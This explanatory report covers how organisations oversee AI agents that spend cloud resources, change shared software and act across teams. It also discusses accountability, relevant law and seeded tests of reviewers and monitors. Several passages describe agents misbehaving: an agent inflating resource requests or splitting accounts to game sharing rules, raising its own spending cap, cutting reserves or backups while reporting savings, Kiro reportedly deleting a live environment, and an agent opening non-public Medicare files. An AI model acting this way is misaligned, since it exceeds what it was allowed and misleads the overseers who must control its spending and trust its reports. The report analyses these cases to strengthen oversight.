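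Eight hours is a realistic delay. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, although in its advice on budgets it promises new billing data only once a day. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets for its Azure cloud says that cost data usually arrives within 8 to 24 hours and that Azure checks budgets against it every 24 hours. In the worst case, these delays add up to 48 hours, during which the 50 machines would cost $72,000.

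Even then, an alert only sends a message. Microsoft states that exceeding a budget doesn't stop anything from running. If the alert arrives at 2 a.m. and nobody reads it until 8, the machines cost another $9,000 in the meantime.

Companies can get faster warnings. Snowflake's *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) announced that customers of its data platform can have budgets updated every hour, at some extra computing cost. According to HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale*, the software company Jamf has a system that calculates each engineer's daily spending on models from usage logs and published prices instead of waiting for billing data. About every 15 minutes, the system checks whether to enforce a limit. InfoQ recommends sending an alert when an agent creates a machine, since AWS records that within minutes. With a delay of 15 minutes, the hotel would lose $375 before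 the warning.

### Limits that act by themselves

Several controls can limit a loss before anybody reads a message:

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hard quota | Refuses requests above a fixed amount, such as 5 machines | Time: 5 machines cost $108,000 if they run for 30 days |
| Spending cap | Stops a service when its cost reaches a set amount | Any spending that the system has not yet counted |
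| Rate limit | Restricts how fast an agent can act, such as 2 new machines an hour | Slow accumulation |
| Expiry date | Switches off a machine or key at a set time unless a person renews it | Everything that happens before then |

A spending cap is the most obvious protection, but it can't take effect until the cost data arrives. If the hotel sets a cap of $2,000, the 50 machines reach it after 80 minutes. If the data arrives 8 hours late, the total will be $14,000 by the time the cap takes effect.

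Google's caps are faster for some services. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that sends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget and pauses the service at 100%. According to IT Brief UK, Google intends the cap to act within minutes for AI services. But according to G-gen's Japanese guide, *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026), the cap covered only four services in July 2026, and ordinary rented machines were not among them. Customers also pay for anything they use before the pause takes effect, so the guide recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit.

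Google lifts the caps automatically at the start of each month, so a runaway job that stops on the 31st can start again the next day. A project's owner can also change its cap, which means an agent with that role could raise its own limit.

A cap can also stop something important. Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* describes a setup, suggested for noncritical work, that stops optional machines at 80% of the budget and all machines at 100%. At the hotel, "all machines" would include the booking site, so a careless experiment could prevent guests from booking. The hotel should therefore keep its agents' experiments in a separate cloud account with its own cap.

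The best protection combines several limits. If the hotel allows 5 machines and switches each one off after 4 hours unless a developer renews it, a forgotten batch costs at most $600. The account should also refuse expensive types of machine that the agent has no reason to use. The hotel also needs to cap each project's total cost to prevent slow overspending such as Amazon's, because a job can stay within an hourly limit for months and still overspend.

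### How the sharing rule affects requests

A quota for each team is simple, but it leaves machines idle when one team needs less than its share and another needs more. Many organisations therefore pool their capacity and divide it according to what teams request. The rule for dividing it affects how much an agent requests.

Suppose teams A, B and C share 100 GPUs and request 20, 50 and 80, or 150 in total. *Proportional sharing* gives each team the same fraction of its request, here two-thirds. *Max-min sharing* meets the smallest requests first and splits the rest equally. An equal split would give each team about 33 GPUs, but A requested only 20, so it gets 20 and the other two teams get 40 each.

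| Team | Request | Proportional | Max-min | Proportional, if C requests 200 | Max-min, if C requests 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 13 | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 33 | 40 | 19 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 53 | 40 | 74 | 40 |

If team C raises its request from 80 to 200 GPUs, it gains 21 GPUs from the other teams under proportional sharing but none under max-min sharing.

An agent could learn to inflate its requests without any intention to deceive. If its records show that the system always grants two-thirds of a request, an agent that needs 80 GPUs may ask for 120. If all three teams' agents do the same, they get what they got before, and next month they may ask for still more. The company can then no longer use the requests to decide how many GPUs to buy.

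There does not seem to be a well-documented case of agents doing this with shared GPUs, but people do respond to such incentives. The Next Web reports that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by how much AI they used, because employees had inflated their use to climb it.

Agents could easily exploit a loophole in max-min sharing. If team C splits its request for 80 GPUs between two accounts that ask for 40 each, the accounts count as separate teams and get about 53 in total. An agent that starts other agents under new accounts could do this by accident. The company should therefore count all of a team's agents together. It also has to check whether teams use what they receive, since team A could request 33 GPUs, get them all, and leave 13 idle.

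### When allocation should be automatic

Demand can change faster than people can respond. If a television programme featured the hotel, its site could get ten times its usual number of visitors within five minutes, and guests would give up before the on-call engineer had opened a laptop. A 20-minute outage would also use nearly half of the site's monthly error budget.

Adding unneeded machines costs much less. If the booking site runs on small machines at an assumed $0.50 an hour, 16 extra ones cost $80 for a ten-hour night. So the hotel should let its system move between, say, 12 and 28 machines on its own, and require approval only outside that range.

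An ordinary scaling rule is probably better than an agent for the first few minutes after demand rises, because it responds the same way every time and staff can test it beforehand. An agent is more useful for finding out why demand rose. More machines may not help if a faulty program keeps requesting the same page or if the database is the slow part. In those cases, the agent can recommend a different response or a new range.

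Automatic allocation also uses capacity that would otherwise be wasted. A team's GPUs may be idle at night, when nobody is awake to lend them out. Teams can agree beforehand that borrowed GPUs go back within ten minutes of a request and that jobs running on them save their progress regularly. An agent can then lend and reclaim GPUs without deciding whose work matters more.

### Decisions to keep with people

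*Priorities between teams* depend on what the organisation is trying to achieve, which can't be worked out from a sharing rule. Max-min sharing treats all three teams in the example as equally important. If the company decides that team C's work counts double, a weighted version of the rule gives the teams 20, 27 and 53. An agent can do this calculation, but a manager with authority over all three teams should choose the weights.

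*Interrupting another team's work* should require that team's consent, given at the time or in advance. An agent may judge a job abandoned because its GPUs have been idle for ten minutes, when the job is only loading data. If the agent ends the job, the team loses all progress since the last save. Anthropic's near miss involved hundreds of GPUs, so losing even a few hours of training could have been expensive.

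*Cutting reserve capacity* looks like an improvement until something goes wrong. The hotel's booking site needs 6 machines on an ordinary evening but runs 12, 6 in each of two data centres, so that either centre can serve all the guests alone. An agent told to reduce costs will find 6 machines that seem unnecessary. Removing them halves the bill, and no test fails until a data centre loses power. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* reports that Amazon, Adobe, Citi and other companies are trying to limit their AI costs, so more managers may soon give agents such instructions. The person responsible for the site's reliability should set a minimum capacity that the agent cannot lower.

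The authority to raise an agent's limits belongs to the control plane. The agent may ask for a higher quota and explain why, but it should not hold any role that can change quotas, caps or expiry dates. It also should not be able to get around its limits indirectly, such as by opening a second account or giving another agent a more powerful role.

### What to check each day

A daily check can be short if it shows machines as well as money, since the money figures may be a day old. The supervisor should see:

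- every machine running now, with its purpose, its owner and the time it will switch off
- each agent's use compared with its quota and cap, and any requests the system refused
- an estimate of today's spending from usage logs, along with the cost of each finished task
- the reserve left in each data centre
- any change to limits, roles or sharing rules since yesterday, and who made it

A machine without an owner is a common sign of trouble, because nobody will notice if it is useless or answer for what it does. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) gives instructions for an agent that looks for idle and unlabelled machines and for missing budget alerts, and writes cleanup commands. A person should read those commands before they are run, because an idle machine may be part of the reserve. It is safer to switch an unclaimed machine off for a week before deleting it.

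The supervisor should also investigate when the same set of machines appears twice, as in the DN42 case, or when spending continues but no finished work arrives, as at Amazon. If requests rise every week while actual use stays level, the agent may have learned to request more than it needs. GPUs that are busy when nobody has scheduled a job may be running someone else's work.

Spending may be abnormal even when no warning appears. According to AWS (2026), its tool for detecting unusual spending did not cover other companies' models on its Bedrock service, such as Claude, until 19 August 2026. The display of spending can also fail, and Amazon has confirmed a disruption in December 2025 to Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to view their spending. Occasionally checking the warnings and the display against the list of running machines would reveal a gap in either.

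Supervisors should check falling costs as carefully as rising ones. If an agent reports that it has cut the hotel's bill by 20%, the supervisor should ask what it removed. Deleting forgotten test machines is a real saving, but keeping backups for three days instead of thirty, or running the booking site in only one data centre, exposes the hotel to a risk that nobody agreed to.

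## Who answers when agents act across teams

An agent that deletes backups to cut one team's bill may cause trouble for another team months later, and it is then hard to say who should answer for it. Ordinary code changes raise the same problem when several teams use agents and their software shares data.

Suppose the hotel company has grown into a chain. Team A runs the booking system, team B sends the invoices, and a platform team runs the shared deployment pipeline. Team D runs the phone app guests use to unlock their rooms. All this software reads the same booking records.

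Anna, a product manager in team A, asks her team's agent to put the expected arrival time into the booking record. The agent changes the "arrival" field from a date to a date and time. Team B's agent watches for changes to the data it uses and adapts the invoice software the same day without anybody asking. Petra, the release manager, approves both changes, and the platform team's agent releases them at 15:00. The door app then searches for bookings that start on "12 June", finds only "12 June, 15:00", and issues no keys. By 17:30, when Petra reverses the release, 340 guests have been unable to open their doors.

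Each step passed its own checks:

| Step | Check it passed | What the check left out |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's agent changes the record | Tests of the booking system | Other software that reads the record |
| Team B's agent adapts the invoices | Tests of the invoices with the new record | The door app |
| The platform agent releases both | A canary release with no rise in errors | The door app's "no booking" replies, which do not count as errors |

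Team D changed nothing, so its tests did not run. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore government agency's guidance for companies that deploy agents, warns that several agents together can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone will not predict. It recommends testing agents both individually and together.

### Four separate questions

After a failure like this, people usually ask who is responsible, which can mean at least four things.

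*Who caused it?* Both teams' changes did. Without team A's change, the doors would have opened. If team B's agent had done nothing, the invoices would have failed during the canary release, and the platform agent would have rolled everything back before most guests arrived. By adapting so promptly, team B's agent removed the only warning. It helped cause the failure but was not at fault, because it did nothing wrong.

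*Who must repair it?* The duty falls on whoever is able to do it. Petra can reverse the release within minutes, so she should, even if she had no part in the mistake. The bookings saved since 15:00 are still in the new format, and only team A knows how to convert them. Meanwhile David, who leads team D, has to get 340 people into their rooms, perhaps by having reception hand out plastic keys.

The guests, the hotel managers and perhaps an auditor will want an explanation of what happened. Whoever gives it needs the records of all four teams.

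Refunding each guest $150 would cost $51,000. The company pays because the guests' contract is with the company, not with team A. It can decide separately whether to charge a team's budget, based on what would make teams more careful.

Combining these questions does practical harm. If people assume that whoever makes the repair was at fault, an engineer may hesitate to touch a failing system. If the team that explains the failure also has to pay for it, the explanation will probably leave something out.

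### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty *the problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to judge each person's own contribution, and to ask whether the person acted under compulsion or in ignorance, though ignorance is no excuse if the person should have found out. He rejected making the person at the top answer for everything, because that ignores what the person could know or control. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, because then nobody in particular has to answer.

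Anna did not know that the door app read the arrival field, and she had no way to find out. Amir, the lead developer who set up team A's agent, could have checked the database's access logs, but nobody had told him to. David knew that his app depended on the field but had never told team A. Each person's share of the responsibility is small compared with 340 locked doors. Agents make these shares smaller, because no person decided to change the invoice software that day. An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so people have to take responsibility for its share.

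Responsibility often falls on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared operators of automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having little control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, although a misleading light on their control panel had suggested that an open valve was closed.

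In the hotel case, the nearest human is Petra. Her approval is on record, and she approves about 20 releases a day, or 100 a week. Her screen showed passed tests and a clean canary release, but nothing about doors. If the company records the cause as "release manager's error", it will probably tell her to be more careful, and the next change to a shared record will fail in the same way.

Brian Houck's summary of *The AI-Native Developer*, a study of how AI is changing developers' work, describes a possible future in which this becomes an ordinary job. The "Software Signatory" is rewarded for the number of approvals and blamed when something fails. A company can guard against this by asking what the approver could have seen, how much time they had, and what would have happened if they had refused. If Petra had no information that would have justified a refusal, her approval only put her name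 on the release.

### Four rules a company could adopt

Barnes and colleagues found little in research papers or vendors' documents on pipeline agents about where an agent's authority ends and who takes over from it. A company therefore has to set its own rule, and there are four simple options.

*The requester answers.* Under this rule, Anna is responsible because she asked for the arrival time. The rule discourages careless requests and usually lets people quickly identify who is responsible. But Anna has never seen the code, and her request was sensible. The rule also doesn't cover team B's change, which nobody requested.

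*The agent's owner answers.* The owner is the person who sets an agent's instructions and permissions, so Amir would answer for team A's agent, Ben for team B's and Petra for the platform's. This is the best rule when one agent does something it shouldn't, because its owner can take away the permission it misused. But here all three agents did what their owners intended. Amir, Ben and Petra could each show that their agent passed its checks, and the problem of many hands would return.

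*The owner of the affected service answers.* David will hear about the locked doors first and knows the app best, so he is a good person to lead the immediate response. But it would be unfair to make him answer for the cause, because he did not know a change was coming. Other teams would also have less reason to be careful, since David would have to deal with their mistakes. He might protect himself by refusing all changes to the booking record.

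Making the platform team answer for every change would overload its supervisor, Petra. The team can stop any change, since all of them pass through its pipeline, but Petra doesn't know what the arrival field means to the door app. To answer for its meaning, she would have to learn every team's software, and all the company's changes would wait for her.

Each rule fits one of the four questions fairly well and does badly when a company applies it to all of them.

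### A workable assignment

A better arrangement gives each question to a person who has the power to do something about it:

| Question | Who answers in this case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is the change safe for every team? | Amir, as owner of the change | He can redesign it, delay it or withdraw it |
| Who restores the service? | Petra | She can roll back without asking anyone |
| Who looks after the guests meanwhile? | David | He knows the app and the other ways to open a door |
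| Who repairs the bookings saved in the new format? | Amir | His team knows both formats |
| Who explains what happened? | Ines, an incident lead from outside the four teams | She can see all the records and has no team to defend |
| Who bears the cost? | Marta, the director above all four teams, decides | She can spread the cost or charge a team that skipped a step |

Each of them needs a deputy for nights and holidays. Amir remains the owner until every team that reads the record has adapted to the change, even if his own part finished weeks earlier.

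Singapore's framework lists similar roles but divides them among leaders, product teams, security teams and users. In its example from the accounting firm PwC, a system of three agents drafts reports. One person answers for whether the system suits its purpose, a risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists approve each report. This division works for a single product, but in the hotel case, teams A, B and D are all product teams, and the failure happened between them.

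The company therefore also needs a rule for changes that cross a team boundary:

1. The platform team keeps a list of the software that reads each shared record. It compiles the list from the database's own access logs, because people forget what they have connected.
2. An agent may add a field to a shared record after notifying the teams on the list. It may not remove a field or change what one means until a named person in each of those teams agrees. Silence counts as a refusal.
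3. The pipeline runs the tests of every team on the list against the new record, including those of teams that changed nothing.
4. An agent that adapts its software to another team's change reports this to the owner of the change.
5. The platform agent releases one team's change at a time and tells the other teams' on-call engineers when it starts.

The second step alone would have kept the doors working, because Team A's agent would have left the date where it was and put the arrival time in a new field, which the door app would have ignored. Amir would have learned from the fourth step that at least one other team depended on the old format.

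Getting everyone's agreement takes time. If four teams read the record and each has a 90% chance of answering within a day, a change has about a 34% chance of waiting longer than a day, assuming the teams' delays are unrelated. Adding a field avoids the wait, but old fields accumulate, and someone eventually has to ask permission to remove them.

The agents also change. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review, such as a new model or a modified tool, and matching the depth of the review to the risk. If Ben moves team B's agent to a newer model, it may start to adapt the invoices in cases where the old one would have stopped and asked. Ben should tell the other teams about the change, even though the invoice software is the same.

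### Identities, delegation and logs

Ines can explain the failure only if the records show which agent did what and on whose authority. If the agents used Anna's and Ben's logins, the records would name Ben as the person who rewrote the invoice software, even though he was on holiday that day.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It proposes a project that would let access systems distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the users it acts for, and record which agent took each action. Software deployment is one of the draft's three suggested uses.

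Singapore's framework is more specific. Each agent should have its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically, meaning with a secret key that other agents and people do not have. A central register should list every agent and its permissions. The records should also show the capacity in which an agent acted, since it may act for a particular person or on its own. In the hotel case, they would look roughly like this:

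| What the record shows | Booking change | Invoice change | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | A sub-agent started by team A's agent | Team B's agent | The platform agent |
| On whose authority | Anna's request that morning | A standing instruction that Ben wrote in March | Petra's approval at 14:50 |
| What it could do | Propose changes to the booking code | Propose changes to the invoice code | Release the two approved versions |
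| When the authority ended | When the task was finished | Never | After the release |

Ines would learn from this table, but could not learn from the code, that Team B's agent was following an instruction with no end date. Ben may have forgotten about the instruction.

Permissions may shrink at each step from person to agent to sub-agent, but they should never grow. Anna can't read guests' card numbers, so team A's agent should not be able to read them on her behalf, and neither should any agent it starts. IMDA offers this as a rule of thumb for people and their agents. It also acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when agents start sub-agents or when one agent serves several people with different permissions.

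The framework allows an agent's identity to belong to a department or to another agent, but a department cannot explain past decisions. The company should be able to trace every chain of ownership back to one person, and to reassign the agent when that person leaves.

Authority can also be defined much more narrowly than by job title. One of IMDA's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the largest total it may pay out. The system blocks and records any attempt to exceed these limits. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, and the case study gives no figures on how well the system works.

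The log should be stored where agents can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Each entry can include a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If somebody later alters entry 40, the code calculated from it will no longer match the one stored in entry 41. A person with full control of the log could recalculate every code, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system that nobody in the four teams controls.

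Where possible, log entries should come from the systems that received the agent's commands. A log can reliably show that team B's agent changed the invoice software at 11:20, but it is much less reliable for explaining why. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could record their intent as well as their actions, but the Singapore framework warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

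NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a talk scheduled for November, Galluzzo (2026) says the paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page at NIST's NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments but still lists the project description as future work. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) A company that needs agent identities now can use existing standards listed in the paper. For example, SPIFFE gives each running program an identity it can prove, and SCIM can create an identity in many systems and later revoke it.

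### A human signature on AI-assisted code

Linux developers already had a way to record who handled each change to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every contribution carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by", followed by a person's name, and maintainers who pass the change on add their own lines.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, check its licence, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. The rule grew out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, the developer who wrote the rule down, did not promise to enforce it.

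Disclosing which tool helped has been more controversial. The document first asked contributors to name the agent and the model. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing this with "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), arguing that the model's name gave software companies free advertising and readers little information. Another proposal on the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread would have removed the disclosure entirely. Both left the human signature unchanged. The signature seems more important for accountability, although a record of the model would help if one model turned out to make the same mistake everywhere.

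Legally, the signature confirms only that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, not that the code works. The duty to review the code and take responsibility for it comes from the documentation. Each signature also covers only one change, so in the hotel case Amir, Ben and Petra could each have honestly signed for their part and the doors would still have stayed shut. Where people sign more than they can read, the rule may only determine in advance who will be blamed for failures they had little control over.

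### Amazon and the Kiro interruption

The failure of Amazon's Cost Explorer in December 2025 led to a public dispute about who or what was responsible. The Financial Times linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

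Amazon publicly replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business was entirely false. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans* reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence because a person could have made the same mistake, and objects that no person made it in this case.

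The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the newspaper's sources described what carried out the deletion, while Amazon described which control failed. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro did this. Hart (2026) reports in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. That detail would reconcile the two accounts.

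If that is right, "user error" is a poor description, because the person who started Kiro may not be the person who set up the role it used. Only a narrower credential made for the task would have helped. The user had too much power, so the principle that an agent should have no more power than its user would not have restricted the agent enough.

Amazon then introduced further safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This is an ordinary separation of duties, and it should make it harder for one person and one agent to delete a live system, unless reviewers tire of the requests and start approving them without checking.

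Amazon issued a second public correction, about incidents at its shopping site, on 11 March 2026, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Amazon said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have. This explanation is more useful than "user error" alone because it identifies something the company can repair. Nobody outside Amazon can check either account, since its detailed reviews are internal.

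### The Medicare portal and late notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The delay was itself a failure, whatever the files contained, because for about three months the people responsible for the portal could not investigate the access, check whether the same route was still open, or decide whether to notify anyone.

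The two organisations would normally each hold only part of the evidence, so each would need the other's help to understand what happened. The portal's owner can see that something requested a file, but the request may look like one from an ordinary visitor. The agent's operator can see the agent's task and everything it opened, but may not know that the files were meant to be private. If the agent identified its operator with every request, the portal's staff would at least know whom to contact. NIST's project will not settle this soon, because the draft leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

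Laws on data breaches are a weak remedy for this kind of delay. They usually put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, and the deadline runs from when that organisation learns of or suspects a breach. It therefore can't start while only the agent's operator knows. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, the organisation has 72 hours to tell the regulator after learning of a breach. Australian law gives it 30 days to assess a breach it suspects.

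An organisation that discovers its agent in somebody else's system should tell the system's owner straight away, before finishing its own investigation. The first message needs only the time of access, the addresses the agent used, what it opened, and a person to call. The organisation should also preserve the logs and say whether it has kept copies of any files.

Both sides can be responsible. The government may have to answer for how it protected the files, and OpenAI for what its agent did and for how long the government went uninformed. A weakness in the portal would not excuse the agent's operator, just as an incomplete list of dependencies would not excuse Amir for changing a record without checking who used it.

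### What the law adds

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Other laws impose specific duties, but on fewer companies than one might expect.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in Article 14, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. People must be able to understand such a system's limits, override it and stop it. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

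The Act's high-risk list does not include agents that run software as a category. The nearest entry covers *safety components* in the management of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services, data centres and the internet's address system. According to the Act's introductory text, these components directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but the infrastructure can function without them. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The text excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity.

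Article 14 therefore almost certainly does not cover the hotel's agents. It probably does not cover an agent that releases a cloud provider's software either, because that agent operates the service and has no safety function. It could cover an agent that decides when to shut down overheating machines. No court appears to have ruled on how to distinguish agents that are covered from those that are not.

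A company might also come under the Act by using AI to monitor its supervisors. The high-risk list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. IMDA suggests using data analysis to find supervisors whose approvals look unusual, and an AI system that did this in the EU might be high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for the uses on this list were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

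*Financial-audit rules* already apply. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed in the United States must assess their controls over financial reporting each year, and auditors of the larger ones must give their own opinion on those controls. Auditors therefore check whether somebody authorised, tested and approved changes to the systems that produce financial figures. In the hotel case, they would focus on team B's invoices and pay little attention to the doors.

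Auditors usually examine a sample of changes. If 5% of changes lacked approval and an auditor tested 25, there would be about a 28% chance of finding none of the unapproved ones. An automated gate is easier to audit, because the auditor can test it once and rely on it for as long as the company can prove that nobody could have altered it. The company can't prove this if an agent is able to edit the gate, even if the agent never has.

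The rules do not require a person to approve every change. However, under the US auditing standard, auditors consider whether the people who operate a control have the authority and competence to do so, and it is unclear how an agent would meet that test. Ben's standing instruction from March would be hard to defend as approval for a change made in June. The company would do better to have a named person approve either the agents' changes to invoices or the automated checks that decide whether to allow them.

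*Suppliers' contracts* typically cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, exclude lost profits, and make the customer responsible for how it uses the output. Suppose the chain pays $60,000 a year for its coding agent and loses $51,000 in refunds and $200,000 in cancelled bookings. Even if it proved that the supplier broke the contract, it would recover at most $60,000, and the cancelled bookings might be excluded as lost profits. Here it would probably recover nothing, because the agent did what the supplier had promised.

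IMDA advises companies to specify in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the supplier leaves gaps. It also suggests asking for a separate identity for each agent and a log of the tools it uses. A customer should add a deadline for reporting incidents and a right to see the relevant records afterwards. Small customers may not be able to change a large supplier's terms, and will then have to limit what the agent can access or buy insurance.

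The guests have a simpler claim against the chain, since they paid for rooms they could not enter. A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a fare. The decision does not bind other courts.

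The EU's new product liability law treats software as a product and will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so it would do little for guests whose only harm was spending two hours in a lobby.

Much less is known about how liability is divided among the company that runs an agent, the one that sells it and the one that made the model. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what a party to automated trades knew when its program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had known, because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. The lower court judge had noted that the law might have to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. No court appears to have decided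 how the *Quoine* reasoning applies to an agent that chose its own steps, or how to divide the loss when agents from three teams each did their part correctly.

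## Testing whether the oversight works

A company can name an owner for every control and still not know whether the controls work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a person in charge, whom the researchers call the operator, who discovered that several of her controls did not work. Coding agents wrote the software that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and help with notes. The operator had no formal training in software engineering. She could not have built the platform alone, and she could not realistically check it by reading all its code.

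She kept control of the points where an agent's work would become permanent. She approved the approach before an agent wrote any code, tried the result in staging, and decided what went into production. Agents could propose lessons for the rulebook they read at the start of each session, but she had to approve each one. A separate agent that had not seen the coding agent's conversation reviewed each change. Coding agents had no access to production data.

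This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. She could not see whether a backup was usable, so she relied on automated checks for that, and some of them failed:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in making a backup had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks return nothing and 76 of the other 80 pass, such a report shows 95%, although only 76 checks have passed.
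- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

The researchers reconstructed this single case afterwards from two interviews and six months of project records. It does not show that the operator's methods reduced faults, or how common such failures are elsewhere. She helped create the controls, so her account may be too favourable, particularly about their successes.

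### Four questions for any check

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these failures. An overseer can turn them into questions about any check.

A check should observe the outcome itself. A message that the backup job has finished doesn't show that the backup is usable, so the hotel should restore last night's backup on a spare machine and count the bookings. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar weakness. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news story, some alerts from its training systems concerned agents that had tried to reach outside services. If an agent did not get the information it requested, that counted as a sign the attempt had failed, even though its requests had gone out.

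Each check should leave a dated record showing that it ran. A separate system should raise an alert when a record is overdue, because a check that has stopped running can't raise the alert itself.

*Are missing results visible?* The hotel should compare the results with a list of the checks that were due, and delay the release if a result is missing.

The harm a monitor can do when it is wrong depends on what it is allowed to do. One that only sends alerts can waste people's time, but one that restarts the booking service can take the site down. The limit of one approved repair before calling a person should apply to monitors as well as agents.

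### Why confidence is not evidence

A *seeded test* inserts a known fault, or a harmless imitation of a dangerous action, to see whether a person or a check catches it. The operator, who said "I don't trust a test just because it passes," tested her checks this way. She recreated a failure on purpose and confirmed that the check caught it.

Asking reviewers how well they do is a poor substitute for testing them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not reveal. One program, for example, added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the fault in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

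In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and in five of those they did not recognise it. A seeded test should therefore record where the review went wrong, because a reviewer who never tests refunds needs different help from one who sees a wrong total and accepts it.

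Regulators in other fields already require seeded tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that US airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo, Mengesha and their colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI and so has some interest in recommending them. They found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

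### How to run a seeded test safely

The same procedure works for reviewers and most automated checks:

1. Someone outside the team chooses the faults, starting with past incidents and the mistakes that would do the most harm. The choice matters a great deal. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed between 8% and 75% of the faults, depending on the task, so a company could get almost any score by choosing easy or hard ones.
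2. The organiser writes down who should catch each fault, and how soon.
3. The organiser makes sure that a miss does no harm. The code platform keeps a list of test changes and refuses to merge them, whatever the reviewer decides. Neither reviewers nor agents can read the list. Imitation commands go to a decoy database of made-up guests. The organiser tries this block with a harmless change before using it for a real test.
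4. The faults arrive during ordinary work, including busy afternoons. Some sound changes that look suspicious should arrive too, to measure false alarms.
5. The reviewer learns the answer straight after deciding. The organiser then removes the fault and checks that no copy remains, because agents imitate patterns they find in code.
6. The team repairs the weakness and repeats the test with a different fault.

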